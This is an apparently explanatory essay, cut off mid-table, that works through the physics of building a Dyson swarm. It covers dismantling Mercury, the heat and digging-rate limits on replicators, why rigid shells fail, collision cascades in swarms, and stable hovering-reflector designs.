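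The satellites would be small. To supply 18 terawatts, each of the 5.5 billion satellites would need to provide about 3.3 kilowatts. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so sunlight there is about 590 watts per square metre. Smith gives 387 because of a mistaken distance of 1.88, which is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. At 21 per cent efficiency and with no other losses, each mirror would need an area of 27 square metres. Losses in sending the power to Earth would increase that, perhaps to several hundred square metres.

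But the stations can't be small. Smith describes a beam 50 metres wide landing on an array 200 metres in radius. The Sun is about a third of a degree wide seen from Mars, so light from even a flawless mirror spreads by 6 metres per kilometre. From an orbit 300 kilometres up, it would cover a patch at least 1.8 kilometres wide. A lens can reduce the spread only if the beam leaves through a wider opening. The receiver's size therefore depends on the orbit's height, and making the mirrors smaller doesn't help.

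Smith chose Mars over Mercury mainly because it is easier to reach. By Smith's figures, a spacecraft must change its speed by 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mercury and by only 2.8 at Mars. The difference matters for a project that depends on regular shipments from Earth. A self-replicating seed would need to make the trip only once, and it would get about fifteen times as much sunlight at Mercury as at Mars.

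The central base would also be a large industry, because it would have to build and launch about three and a half satellites a second to finish in fifty years. Smith's comparison shows that a builder can put simple parts in space and complicated ones on the ground, but not that one base is better than a thousand. Even a single base would need many receiving sites around the planet to keep the satellites in contact with a station.

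### Where the size of the machines enters

Of these calculations, only the one in Sandberg's blog post makes the total time depend on the size of the machines. Freitas and Merkle found that a replicator's copying time tends to rise with the fourth root of its mass, and Sandberg multiplies that time by the number of doublings needed to build a light foil swarm around the Sun. Replicators the size of bacteria would finish in 32 hours and 100-ton ones in 378 years. Sandberg rejects the 32-hour figure because there wouldn't be enough energy to lift the material so fast.

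The formula counts doublings from a starting mass of one kilogram, whatever the replicator weighs. Starting from a single replicator of each size instead changes the times to about 58 hours for the small machines and 290 years for the large ones. The small machines are still far faster, but that advantage depends entirely on the trend line, which is weak evidence about machines.

The Mercury plan suggests a firmer limit on how much small machines could speed up the work. Its equation includes energy, mass, area and delay, but not machine size. Smaller machines would help if they shortened the delay, for example by refining rock faster, or if the mines would otherwise grow too slowly to use the available power. They couldn't shorten the time a collector spends travelling to its place in orbit, which is part of the delay. If that trip took one Mercury year (88 days) and everything else were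 instantaneous, dismantling the planet would still take about three and a half years.

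## Heat, digging rate and raw materials as limits on small machines

Dismantling Mercury in a few years would mean moving rock far faster than any mine does now. A commenter on *How to take over the universe in three easy steps* doubted that duck-sized probes could manage it, and estimated that finishing in around a year would mean removing a thousand tonnes an hour from every square metre of the planet. Mercury's mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kg, divided by its surface area of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, gives 4.4 million tonnes per square metre. Over the 8,766 hours in a year, that is about 500 tonnes an hour, so the commenter's rate would finish the job in about six months.

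### Digging 500 tons an hour

At Mercury's average density, 500 tons of rock and metal would fill a column one square metre at the base and 93 metres high. Removing that much every hour would lower the ground by about 2.6 centimetres a second. Each square kilometre would yield 4.4 trillion tons in the year, about 44 times the raw material humanity extracts from the whole Earth annually. The 31-year plan reaches nearly the same rate by its end, because it removes most of the planet in the last few years.

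Machines much larger than ducks couldn't dig fast enough either. The biggest excavators in German coal mines weigh around 14,000 tons and dig up to 240,000 cubic metres a day. If such machines covered Mercury side by side, each taking up about 10,000 square metres, they would lower the ground by one metre an hour. That is about a ninetieth of the required rate, and the soil over a coal seam is softer than Mercury's rock.

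Size makes little difference to how fast a single layer of diggers can cut. If an excavator is half as big in every dimension and its cutting edge moves at the same speed, each bucket holds an eighth as much but fills twice as often. The machine digs a quarter as much from a quarter of the ground, so the rate per square metre is unchanged. A layer of one-kilogram probes, 25 to the square metre, would have to remove 140 kilograms per square metre every second, which is more than five times the probes' mass. A layer of large machines would have to remove just as much. The commenter's number is therefore a stronger objection to the schedule than to small machines.

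Small machines are worse than large ones at hauling the rock away. A mass driver needs hundreds of metres of track, so many diggers have to share one. A mass driver serving a square 100 metres on a side would take in 1,400 tons a second. A broad conveyor suits that flow better than robots carrying a kilogram each, which would have to make 1.4 million deliveries a second.

A builder with more time avoids most of these problems. If the work takes a century, the ground has to sink by 93 centimetres an hour, which the German excavators could just match in soft ground if they covered the planet. If it takes a thousand years, a tenth as many excavators would be enough. The diggers can also expose more rock by cutting pits and terraces. But lifting 500 tons an hour from one square metre takes about 1.3 gigawatts at first, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and some of that power turns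 into heat.

### How fast a planet can lose heat

Mercury has practically no air and no water to carry heat away, so heat from machines on the ground has to leave as radiation. thequantummilkman uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law to work out how much can leave:

*P* = σ*AT*⁴

Here *P* is the power that a surface of area *A* radiates at temperature *T*, in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Doubling *T* multiplies the radiated power by sixteen.

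Suppose that for every joule that lifts material, another joule becomes heat on the ground. The builder can then spend energy on lifting no faster than the surface can radiate, and the shortest possible time is

*t* = *U* / (σ*AT*⁴)

where *U* is Mercury's binding energy, 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. At 2,000 K each square metre radiates 0.9 megawatts and the whole planet about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, so the work takes 840 years. This treats the surface as constant, but it shrinks as the planet does. Adding up the time layer by layer makes every result two thirds longer.

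| Surface temperature | Time with Mercury's present surface | Time with a shrinking surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | 50 years | 90 years |

The lower rows are hardly realistic. Iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at about 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, with one of the highest known melting points, melts near 4,000 K. thequantummilkman notes that refrigeration wouldn't help, because a refrigerator's hot side must be hotter than its surroundings and would itself melt.

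These times increase with the share of energy the machines waste. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the delivered power goes into lifting. If the rest became heat on the ground, the job would take about 7,600 years at 2,000 K. To lift most of the planet in four years at that temperature, the machines could waste only half a per cent as much energy as they used for lifting.

Receiving the power is probably the hardest step to make that efficient. Bradbury hoped that receivers tuned to a single colour of laser light would turn 70 to 90 per cent of it into electricity. Even at 90 per cent, a receiver produces one watt of heat for every nine watts of useful power, and ordinary semiconductors fail well below 1,000 K. With receivers at 500 K, dismantling Mercury would take about 24,000 years, even if every other machine were perfect and the Sun added no heat.

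The formula doesn't include the size or number of machines, so a million excavators heat the ground as much as a quadrillion microscopic ones that waste the same total energy. The heat limit also makes the digging rate less of an obstacle. At 2,000 K, the builder can remove an average of 600 kilograms an hour from each square metre, which lowers the ground by about 11 centimetres an hour. Today's excavators could dig that fast if they could survive the temperature. Pits and terraces don't help with heat, because their walls radiate mostly at each other.

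### When copying speed stops mattering

The same law limits self-replicating machines on the Earth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) applies it to the "grey goo" scenario, in which microscopic robots turn the Earth's living matter into copies of themselves. If each robot copied itself in 100 seconds and heat were no problem, the robots could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours.

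Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of robots releases 100 megajoules of heat. If the robots have to keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 300 K (27 °C), they reach the heat limit when they make up 0.001 per cent of the biomass. After that, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because there is twice as much material to convert and the planet cannot shed heat any faster. The last 17 doublings take about seven months. Keeping the warming to 4 °C would extend the process to 20 months. Beyond the limit, robots that could copy themselves in one second would convert the biomass no faster than robots that took 100 seconds.

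Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the result depends heavily on Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules. Plants use 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon by Freitas's own estimate, and at 10 megajoules the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that the robots could pump heat away from where they were feeding, and that they could cut living things up quickly and leave the most energy-intensive processing for later.

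McCluskey's suggestions would also suit a builder on Mercury. Digging and launching have to happen on the planet, but the rock can be refined in space. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes a similar point about finished Dyson swarms, whose collectors, factories and radiators needn't be in the same place.

### Raising the radiators or carrying the heat away

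When Eugene Leitl raised the heat objection in a 1999 exchange, Bradbury proposed putting radiators above the planet on diamond towers. Fluid would circulate through the towers, and gaps between the radiators would let power beams reach the ground. thequantummilkman suggests resting the radiators on orbital rings instead. An orbital ring is a band of material that circles a planet fast enough to hold up a platform. The platform floats above the band on magnets and stays still relative to the ground.

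Radiators packed close together heat one another, so the area of their outer boundary limits how much heat can escape. Dismantling Mercury in 31 years with radiators at 1,000 K, and with half the energy wasted, would require a boundary about 430 times the planet's surface area, which is a sphere 51,000 kilometres in radius. At one kilogram per square metre, the figure Bradbury assumed for such panels, the sphere would have only a ten-millionth of Mercury's mass. The difficulty would be holding it up and pumping coolant that far. A cable hanging from orbit wouldn't work, because Mercury rotates so slowly that a satellite staying above one point on the ground would have to orbit at a distance where the Sun's gravity would pull it away.

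The European Space Agency (ESA) had to solve a small version of this problem for its Mercury orbiter. The orbiter turns around once every Mercury year to keep its radiator facing cold space and out of the sunlight. Angled titanium fins let the craft's heat out and reflect infrared radiation from the planet. Radiators above a white-hot mining site would need much stronger shielding. Raised radiators favour large systems because pipes must connect every hot machine to panels thousands of kilometres away, although the panels themselves could be small and numerous.

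Bradbury expected the planet itself to absorb the first waste heat, but its capacity is limited. Heating all of Mercury by 1,500 degrees takes about 2.5 × 10²⁹ joules, a seventh of its binding energy. Heat also travels slowly through rock. By thequantummilkman's figures, it would spread only about 25 metres in ten years.

The departing rock could also carry heat away. Bradbury imagined pouring molten planet into vessels of sapphire or tungsten carbide and launching them hot. A kilogram of rock that leaves 1,500 degrees hotter than it started carries away about 0.75 megajoules, while lifting it from the present surface takes 9 megajoules. Hot cargo could therefore remove all the waste heat only if the machines wasted no more than about 8 per cent as much energy as they spent on lifting. Heat would then set no minimum time, because faster launching would also remove heat faster. The method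 suits the cold outer layers best, because most of Mercury's mass is in an iron core that is already near or above its melting point. *Eternity in six hours* notes that cooling the core might itself be a problem. Large vessels would be better for carrying hot cargo, since they need less wall for each ton they hold.

### Catching rock from orbit

Another of thequantummilkman's proposals keeps most of the heat off the planet. A machine on the ground throws rock a few hundred metres up, into the path of a heavy, cup-shaped satellite that passes at close to escape speed and catches it. On Mercury, throwing a kilogram 300 metres up takes about 1,100 joules, compared with 9 million to launch it at escape speed. The impact releases about 9 million joules per kilogram, but this heats the satellite, which can cool down in space.

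If the satellite weighs a hundred times as much as its catch, it warms by about 180 degrees and slows by 42 metres a second, and it must regain that speed before the next pass. If each satellite comes round once a day, the fleet's total mass would have to be nearly 1 per cent of Mercury's to finish in 31 years. If each satellite weighed a million tons, there would be about three trillion of them, making 34 million catches a second. The method therefore needs a vast number of catchers, each much heavier than its load. thequantummilkman does not settle how large a catcher must be to survive the impacts.

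Bradbury also considered a method that needs no machinery on the ground, in which beams would vaporise the planet and the vapour would condense on thin surfaces around it, up to about 100,000 kilometres away. According to thequantummilkman, the Sun's entire output would heat Mercury's surface to 97,000 K, at which iron atoms move at an average of 6 kilometres a second, well above escape speed. With 1/256 of that power, their average speed would halve and only the fastest would escape. Even this reduced power is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ watts, and the 31-year plan has power on that scale only near its end, so vaporisation could at best finish a job that other methods had mostly done.

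### Taking less of the planet, or using asteroids

Lighter collectors are a much easier way to reduce the heat problem. thequantummilkman calculates that lifting a small fraction α of the planet takes about 5α/3 of its binding energy. Foil held up by the pressure of sunlight needs about a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass. The time at 1,000 K then falls from 13,000 years to a little over two, still assuming half the energy is wasted. The builder would strip only about 150 metres of rock from the surface. This works equally well with small and large sheets of foil.

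The asteroid belt could supply the material for the foil instead. It contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, which is less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass but about 73 times what the foil requires. The original collectors, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, would need about 70 times the belt's mass.

Heat limits the dismantling of asteroids less because they are small. For bodies of equal density, the energy needed to pull one apart rises with the fifth power of its radius, but the surface area that radiates heat rises only with the square, so the minimum time to dismantle it rises with the cube. Mercury would take at least 13,000 years, while an asteroid with the same density and a hundredth of the radius would take at least five days.

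Refining doesn't become easier in the same way, because breaking down a kilogram of rock takes about 10 megajoules wherever it is. If all the energy used to refine a stony asteroid 24 kilometres in radius became heat at its surface, the asteroid would need about 140 years at 1,000 K to radiate it away. Spreading the rock out would speed up the cooling. In the exchange with Bradbury, Leitl pointed out that an asteroid's gravity is so weak that material needn't be launched. Machines could move it to the rim, flattening the asteroid and giving it more surface.

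Sunlight in the asteroid belt is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, which slows the early growth, and the collectors have farther to travel. Bradbury suggested mining both at once, or mining Mercury until it became too hot and then using the power gained there to take the asteroids apart one by one. The belt favours many separate operations because its bodies are scattered over hundreds of millions of kilometres, though each operation could still have a large refinery.

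### The case against planet-eating nanoreplicators

Heat limits machines of every size, but raw materials and power are a particular problem for the smallest. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a forum essay, accepts for the sake of argument that molecular machines can copy themselves perfectly, but argues that they still could not be the main tool for converting a planet.

Any machine needs certain elements in fairly fixed proportions. Rocky planets consist mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, with very little carbon, hydrogen or nitrogen. The outer layers of icy moons contain those three elements and oxygen, but almost no metals. Sending a different design to each planet doesn't solve the problem, because the composition of the ground also varies within a planet. A machine designed for the average composition of Mars might end up on a plain of silica, or surrounded by ice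 near a pole.

The machines would have to transport materials to each other. To do that quickly and efficiently, they would join into larger vehicles and clear roads. With so much material arriving from elsewhere, it would make sense to process it in central plants. At that point, the author sees little reason for the machines to be tiny. Changing one element into another would avoid the transport but require particle accelerators and enormous amounts of energy.

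According to Freitas's figures, published designs for diamond-like nanomachines are between 20 and 58 per cent carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is about 0.03 per cent carbon. A replicator made to such a design would have to process between 600 and 1,800 kilograms of average crustal rock to obtain the carbon for one kilogram of itself. NASA's proposed lunar factory, whose elements were chosen to suit the lunar soil, would have needed 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself.

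A commenter replied that designs could adapt, since instructions for many environments take up very little space. The author doubted that anyone could build complex molecular machines mostly from silicon and oxygen, without hydrogen or nitrogen. Another participant answered that molecules with silicon backbones might work, and that other elements make up about a quarter of even the Earth's crust. No one offered a design, so it is unclear how much a clever choice of elements could reduce the transport.

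Rock has almost no chemical energy left to release. Fissile fuel is rare in most places, and fusion is hard even in building-sized reactors. Freitas ruled out the natural radioactivity of ordinary rock because it supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. That leaves sunlight, which is strongest on the day side of Mercury.

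Sunlight there delivers 9,000 watts per square metre, and breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram. With perfect efficiency, one square metre of machines could process

9,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0009 kilograms a second

or about 28 tons a year. At 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, this is a layer 9.5 metres deep. Half the planet is always dark, and the Sun is low over much of the rest, so the average over the whole surface is a quarter of that, 2.4 metres a year. Breaking down all of Mercury with the sunlight that falls on it would take about 600,000 years, before lifting any of it into space.

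The essay acknowledges that orbiting mirrors or power stations could send more energy down. They would also need large, hot radiators and launch paths clear of the beams. The essay concludes that tiny assemblers would be one part of a huge transport network, and that a Dyson swarm would take at least several centuries to build, and more likely many millennia.

The calculation is sound, but the timescale depends heavily on how much of the planet the builder wants. The author dismisses machines that extract only what they need because they would leave the planet largely unchanged, but such machines would be enough for a builder who wanted foil mirrors. With perfect efficiency, the sunlight falling on Mercury could power the refining and lifting of enough rock for a full foil swarm in about 120 years. New collectors would shorten this by sending power back long before the swarm was finished.

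A commenter on *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* thought that nobody expects tiny replicators to do the whole job. In the commenter's view, they would start the exponential growth and build precise tools, which would then build larger ones. Large machines would process most of the material, because many physical processes work better at scale, and these machines wouldn't need to copy themselves. The author agreed with most of this but said that many science fiction writers do imagine replicators doing everything, citing Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. The commenter instead remembered mining robots and mass drivers in the book taking Mercury apart on beamed solar power.

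They also agreed about heat, which the commenter considered a harder problem than energy supply. Taking the Earth apart in under a thousand years would mean getting rid of megawatts of heat from every square metre. Heat takes several days to soak through a metre of rock but less than a millionth of a second to cross a micrometre, so a microscopic machine would always be as hot as its surroundings and almost impossible to insulate. The commenter was fairly sure that any solution would need large structures. Raised radiators would have to be large, but a builder that needed only thin foil could avoid most of the heat by mining small, cold asteroids.

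## Whether the finished structure is a swarm or a single body

Whether the material comes from Mercury or the asteroids, the builder must choose between leaving the finished collectors separate and joining them into one structure. The finished structure is popularly pictured as a solid shell around the star, usually called a Dyson sphere, though Freeman Dyson never meant to propose one.

### What Dyson proposed in 1960

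In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson proposed a way to detect extraterrestrials who weren't trying to communicate. He reasoned that an industry growing by 1 per cent a year would multiply a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, enough to use all of its star's light. If a civilisation spread Jupiter's mass over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the layer would be 2 to 3 metres thick, with room for inhabitants and machinery. The layer would have to radiate its waste heat as infrared, which astronomers could look for.

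Dyson described this layer as a "spherical shell revolving around the sun", and readers took him literally. Bradbury (2001), in the mailing-list message *Re: Dyson shell redux*, recalled that a science magazine was calling it a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks, and that several people wrote to the journal to object. Dyson replied that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible", according to Wright (2020) in *Dyson Spheres*. He had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. The misreading persisted, and in his interview for Web of Stories, Dyson blamed science fiction writers, who had read his phrase "artificial biosphere" as a rigid shell with aliens living on it.

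In 1966 Dyson calculated that rigid structures in space could be up to a million kilometres across. About 360,000 discs of that width would have the same area as a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

### Why a rigid shell fails

A motionless shell around a star is like a dome. Gravity pulls every part of it inwards, and each part leans on its neighbours. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) finds the stress by balancing the weight of a small circular cap against the push of the material around its rim:

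*S* = *GMρ* / 2*r*

Here *M* is the star's mass, *r* the shell's radius and *ρ* the density of its material. The thickness cancels because doubling it doubles both the shell's strength and its weight.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a diamond shell would have to withstand about 1.6 × 10¹² pascals. A reader's note on Dyson's paper estimates that chemical bonds could carry about 10¹¹ pascals if they were all perfectly aligned and shared the load equally. Diamond therefore falls short by a factor of about 15, and real materials, which have flaws, fall much further short.

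The shell would also buckle long before it was crushed. An ideal thin sphere buckles at a stress of about 0.6 times the material's stiffness multiplied by the ratio of thickness to radius. For a diamond shell 3 metres thick, that stress is 13 pascals, roughly the pressure under a millimetre of water.

A shell of very thin foil could avoid being crushed, because the pressure of sunlight would hold up each part and the parts would not press on one another. Carrigan cites a 1985 calculation by Michael Papagiannis that rules out a rigid shell, but the calculation leaves out this pressure.

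Even a foil shell would drift off centre. If it shifts, the star pulls harder on each kilogram of the nearer side, but less of the shell lies on that side. These effects cancel exactly, so gravity doesn't pull the shell back. Wright shows that starlight doesn't push it back either. A star shines equally in all directions, so a closed shell that catches all the light gets no net push, whatever its shape.

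The drift is slow, though. A shell knocked sideways at one metre a second would take about 4,700 years to reach the Sun, so there would be plenty of time to correct it with thrusters. Wright estimated that a shell with Jupiter's mass, disturbed by a planet of the same mass, would use itself up as propellant within centuries, while a lighter shell would last longer. Stress is the more serious problem because it rules out a heavy shell altogether, while drift only means that a shell has to be steered.

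A further problem, Smith notes, is that a shell would be especially prone to drift during construction. The unfinished shell would have no complete dome to support it and no balanced position around the star, so the builder would have to hold up every section until the last one was in place.

### How soon an unsteered swarm destroys itself

Separate collectors avoid the stress but can hit each other. In *Ground to Dust* (2025), Brian Lacki of Breakthrough Listen, a search for signs of extraterrestrial technology, asks how long a swarm would survive after its makers abandoned it. He wants to know whether telescopes could find such relics.

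Suppose *N* units, each with area *A*, move on randomly tilted orbits within a thick spherical layer of radius *R* and thickness *d*. The layer's volume is about 4π*R*²*d*, so the number of units per cubic metre is

*n* = *N* / (4π*R*²*d*)

A unit that moves at speed *v* relative to the others sweeps out a volume *Av* every second. The average time before it hits something is therefore

*t* = 1 / (*nAv*) = 4π*R*²*d* / (*NAv*)

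The covering fraction *F* is the total area of the units divided by the area of the sphere, *NA*/4π*R*². On random orbits, units approach each other at roughly the orbital speed, which is 2π*R* divided by the orbital period *T*. If the layer is as thick as its radius, substituting both gives

*t* = *T* / (2π*F*)

A complete swarm, with *F* equal to one, therefore has a collision time of about a sixth of an orbit. (Some of its units would shade others, so on random orbits it would catch only about 63 per cent of the light.)

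| Swarm on random orbits | Collision time | Cascade time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, at the Earth's distance | 0.16 years (58 days) | 0.0063 years (2.3 days) |
| Complete, at Mercury's distance | 14 days | 6 hours |
| 340 Earth-sized plates, at the Earth's distance | 1 million years | 41,000 years |

The row for Mercury's distance applies Lacki's formulas at the distance where Armstrong and Sandberg put their collectors. The 340 plates belong to a different kind of project, a beacon with just enough plates that an observer in any direction would see one cross the star's face. Together they cover less than a millionth of the sky around the star.

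The formula does not include the size of the units. If a builder cuts every collector into four, each piece is a quarter as big a target, but there are four times as many pieces to hit it. The swarm has four times as many collisions, each destroying a quarter as much, so it loses area at the same rate.

Having fewer units delays the first collision, which comes after roughly the collision time divided by the number of units. That is about 3,000 years for 340 plates and about 15 seconds for a complete swarm of discs, each a million kilometres wide.

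The cascade time is shorter than the collision time because debris does most of the damage. Lacki assumes that shattering a unit takes 100 kilojoules per kilogram, about two and a half times the usual figure for satellites. At 30 kilometres a second, a fragment carries 450 megajoules per kilogram, so a fragment with a 4,500th of a unit's mass can shatter the unit. Most of the first debris is smaller than that and only gouges craters, but these impacts throw out larger chunks, some of which can shatter other units.

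Stronger materials would help only a little. Lacki estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts much above 11 kilometres a second. At that limit, the formula for a complete swarm at the Earth's distance still gives a cascade time of about 55 days.

These are order-of-magnitude results. Lacki's simulation mixes identical flat units evenly and uses a single collision speed and a single value for strength. The table also omits the fact that two round units collide whenever their centres come within two radii of each other, which makes the target area four times larger and the collision time four times shorter. More importantly, the simulation starts with random orbits, which no builder would choose.

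### Why a dense swarm needs crossing orbits

A careful builder would put the units in belts, with many units sharing each circular orbit. The belts would need every tilt to catch light leaving the star in all directions. But two circles of the same size centred on the star always cross at two points, just as any two meridians meet at the poles. Belts with different tilts must therefore orbit at different distances from the star to avoid crossing.

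This limits how much light they can catch. If the units are *w* wide and packed edge to edge, a belt of radius *R* covers *w*/2*R* of the sphere and needs a layer about *w* thick to itself. Adding up the layers from an inner radius *R*₁ to an outer radius *R*₂ gives

*F* = ½ ln(*R*₂/*R*₁)

The width of the units cancels out here too. A layer a tenth as thick as its radius could cover at most about 5 per cent of the sphere without crossings. Even with no gaps within or between its belts, a complete swarm would have to extend to 7.4 times its inner radius, for example from Mercury's orbit into the asteroid belt. Very flat units that always faced the Sun could fit in thinner layers, but a slight wobble would make them touch.

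Lacki reaches the same conclusion with a similar count. In a compact, nearly complete swarm, belts must cross, so the units in each belt must pass through gaps in the others at up to tens of kilometres a second. Every unit needs working engines and navigation for as long as the swarm exists.

A sparser swarm without crossings would last longer unattended, but not indefinitely. Jupiter's gravity gradually stretches steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses. At the Earth's distance, orbits only 1.1 per cent out of round make collisions fast enough to shatter units. The swarm's own gravity can have the same effect. Units with the same mass per square metre as a metre-thick layer of water would total 47 Earth masses and disturb one another's orbits within about 7,000 years, while foil close to the weight that sunlight can support would take billions of years.

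Lacki's best arrangement gives neighbouring belts almost the same tilt, so the first collisions are gentle. But units that bounce pass their motion from belt to belt, and the orbits become random after perhaps tens of collision times. Wide gaps between belts could keep this from spreading. Hooks that made colliding units stick together would also help, although the swarm would thin out as the units clumped.

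*Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) changes little in this argument. It gives the collision time only to an order of magnitude and drops the factor of 2π, so the figure for a complete swarm at the Earth's distance is a year instead of two months. It also estimates that Jupiter would take around 150,000 years to stretch an orbit at that distance and bring it back. The paper repeats that orderly belts don't lengthen the collision time once they overlap, because units with similar orbits meet more slowly but are packed more densely. Reflectors that hover on sunlight instead of orbiting are mentioned in a footnote as a possible exception.

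### An owner who keeps steering

Both of Lacki's papers are about abandoned swarms, and neither shows that a maintained one would fail. A superintelligence that wanted the swarm's power would presumably keep maintaining the collectors, and *Ground to Dust* says that active maintenance could prevent the cascade.

A swarm's units could easily correct for the planets' pull on their orbits. Lacki estimates that sunlight could change the speed of even a very heavy unit, at a ton per square metre, by 0.14 kilometres a second in a thousand years. Correcting an orbit that is 1 per cent out of round takes about 0.3 kilometres a second, and the planets would take tens of thousands of years to disturb an orbit that much. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), which considers swarms around black holes, also concludes that small units could hold their places using light pressure and the exhaust from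 their radiators. Units that pass close to each other could instead link briefly by tether and fling each other back on course.

Avoiding collisions at the crossings is harder, and here the size of the units does matter. At the Earth's distance, the full push of sunlight could move a unit about 4 kilometres in a day if it had the mass allowed in the Mercury plan, 3.92 kilograms per square metre. A collector one kilometre wide could therefore dodge with a day's warning. One 1,000 kilometres wide would need about two weeks to move by its own width, and one a million kilometres wide would need more than a year.

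Large units, however, are safer if steering stops. With a speed error of one centimetre a second, a unit drifts a kilometre in little more than a day, enough for a kilometre-wide collector to miss its gap. A collector a million kilometres wide would take about three thousand years to drift by its own width. A builder should therefore prefer large units if it is more worried about a control failure than about stray debris, which smaller units can avoid more easily.

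A swarm's dead units would need to be cleared away. If 1 per cent fail each year, a complete swarm of one-square-kilometre collectors at the Earth's distance loses about 90 million every second, while a swarm of discs a million kilometres wide loses about ten a day, though the total area lost is the same. Lacki suggests self-replicating service craft that collect the wreckage and make new units from it, although sunlight would blow the finest dust away, so the swarm would slowly lose material.

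A builder could also reduce the upkeep by removing the planets that disturb the swarm's orbits. Lacki estimates that taking the Earth apart would use a few days of the Sun's energy output and that ejecting Jupiter from the solar system would use decades of it. A builder that had dismantled Mercury for material might therefore dismantle other planets to keep the orbits stable.

### Structures that stay in place without steering

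*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) finds that a rigid ring or shell can be stable if it surrounds the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. The enclosed body exerts no net force on a shell. The larger body pulls on the shell as if all the shell's mass were at its centre, so the shell can orbit along with the smaller body. A shell knocked slightly off centre oscillates instead of drifting away.

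The smaller body must have less than one ninth of the pair's total mass for a shell, and less than 0.0044 of it for a ring, whose radius must also fall within a limited range. Colin McInnes treats the ring or shell as rigid and so light that it doesn't affect either body, considers only small disturbances, and leaves out the strength of materials.

The result doesn't help a builder who wants to enclose the Sun, because the Sun is heavier than any of its planets. Jupiter is light enough to meet the condition for a ring around it, but it doesn't produce sunlight. In a double star, the smaller star would need to have less than an eighth of its companion's mass. By the usual rule that a star's brightness rises with its mass to the power of 3.5, it would then produce less than 0.1 per cent of the pair's light.

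McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, considers reflectors that sunlight holds motionless against the star's gravity. A large flat disc of uniform weight is always unstable. If it moves slightly closer to the star, gravity becomes stronger than the push of the light and pulls it in further, and if it moves away, the light pushes it out further.

Moving nearly all the mass to a ring around the edge reverses this. As the disc approaches the star, more of gravity's pull on the heavy rim is sideways. The sideways pulls on opposite sides cancel, leaving less force towards the star, so the light pushes the disc back. The reflector is stable if its height above the star is more than 0.71 times its radius. At that limit, and near the Sun's present brightness-to-mass ratio, the whole structure could weigh about 2.6 grams per square metre, with almost all of the mass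 in the rim.

The disc covers about 21 per cent of the sky around the star at its lowest stable height. McInnes says it intercepts a third of the star's energy, but that figure doesn't match the angle the disc covers. Six such discs, arranged like the faces of a cube, would just surround the star. Their edges would intersect unless the builder placed the discs at different distances, and each disc would reflect light onto the others, which McInnes's model doesn't include.

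The model also assumes that each disc is perfectly flat, rigid and reflective, and that spinning keeps it facing the right way. A thin film can't stay rigid when gravity squeezes it towards its centre. McInnes shows that a rotating disc could avoid internal stress if its weight and reflectivity varied from the centre to the edge. A perfectly reflecting disc could avoid it only "if the elements move as independent bodies", which would make it a swarm.

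The other stable design is a dense cloud of small reflectors, which McInnes calls a Dyson bubble. Far from the star, a lone hovering sheet balances equally well at every distance, so nothing holds it in place. In a dense cloud, the inner sheets shade the outer ones, and the force on each sheet becomes

acceleration = −*GM*/*r*² + *β*(*GM*/*r*²) exp(−*nAr*)

where *β* is the ratio of light pressure to gravity without shading, *n* the number of sheets per cubic metre and *A* the area of each. The last factor makes light pressure fall off faster than gravity. A sheet that drifts outwards gets less support and sinks back, and one that drifts inwards gets more and rises. The sheets don't orbit, so they don't cross at high speed.

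Each sheet's weight must suit its depth in the cloud. A perfect mirror in full sunlight can weigh 1.53 grams per square metre, but one that receives only a twentieth of the light must weigh under 0.08 grams. Aluminium film 15 nanometres thick, which McInnes considers thin enough to float and thick enough to reflect, weighs 0.04 grams per square metre. The outer sheets could therefore carry little equipment.

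Scattered light is the weakest part of the model. McInnes treats it as a uniform glow that adds a constant outward push, or no push if both sides of each sheet absorb equally. In either case the cloud can be stable as long as the push isn't too strong. But the star's whole output must eventually leave the cloud, as light or heat, and a uniform glow can't carry energy outwards. Unless the outer sheets let the escaping radiation through, it will push on them too and cancel much of the shading effect.

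McInnes finds that the cloud's own gravity also stabilises it, even without shading. This force would be extremely weak for a foil swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A displaced sheet would take around 55,000 years to complete one oscillation, and ordinary changes in sunlight would disturb it far sooner.

Lacki calls the hovering reflectors "an elegant solution" but warns that they could lose their balance if their steering or reflectivity deteriorated. Lacki had also calculated that the Sun's slow brightening would clear away an unattended swarm of hovering sheets within about 100,000 years. McInnes replies that a dense cloud would only expand until it reached a new balance, and that the ring-edged reflector could tolerate a 73 per cent increase in brightness. The brightening would hardly matter to an owner who could adjust the sheets.

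Sheets of lightweight foil could also orbit in parallel circles that never cross, like lines of latitude, with sunlight holding each circle above or below the star's centre. But near the poles, sunlight must support almost all of a sheet's weight, so this works only with very thin foil.

### Comparing the finished designs

| Design | Mass per square metre | Steering | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
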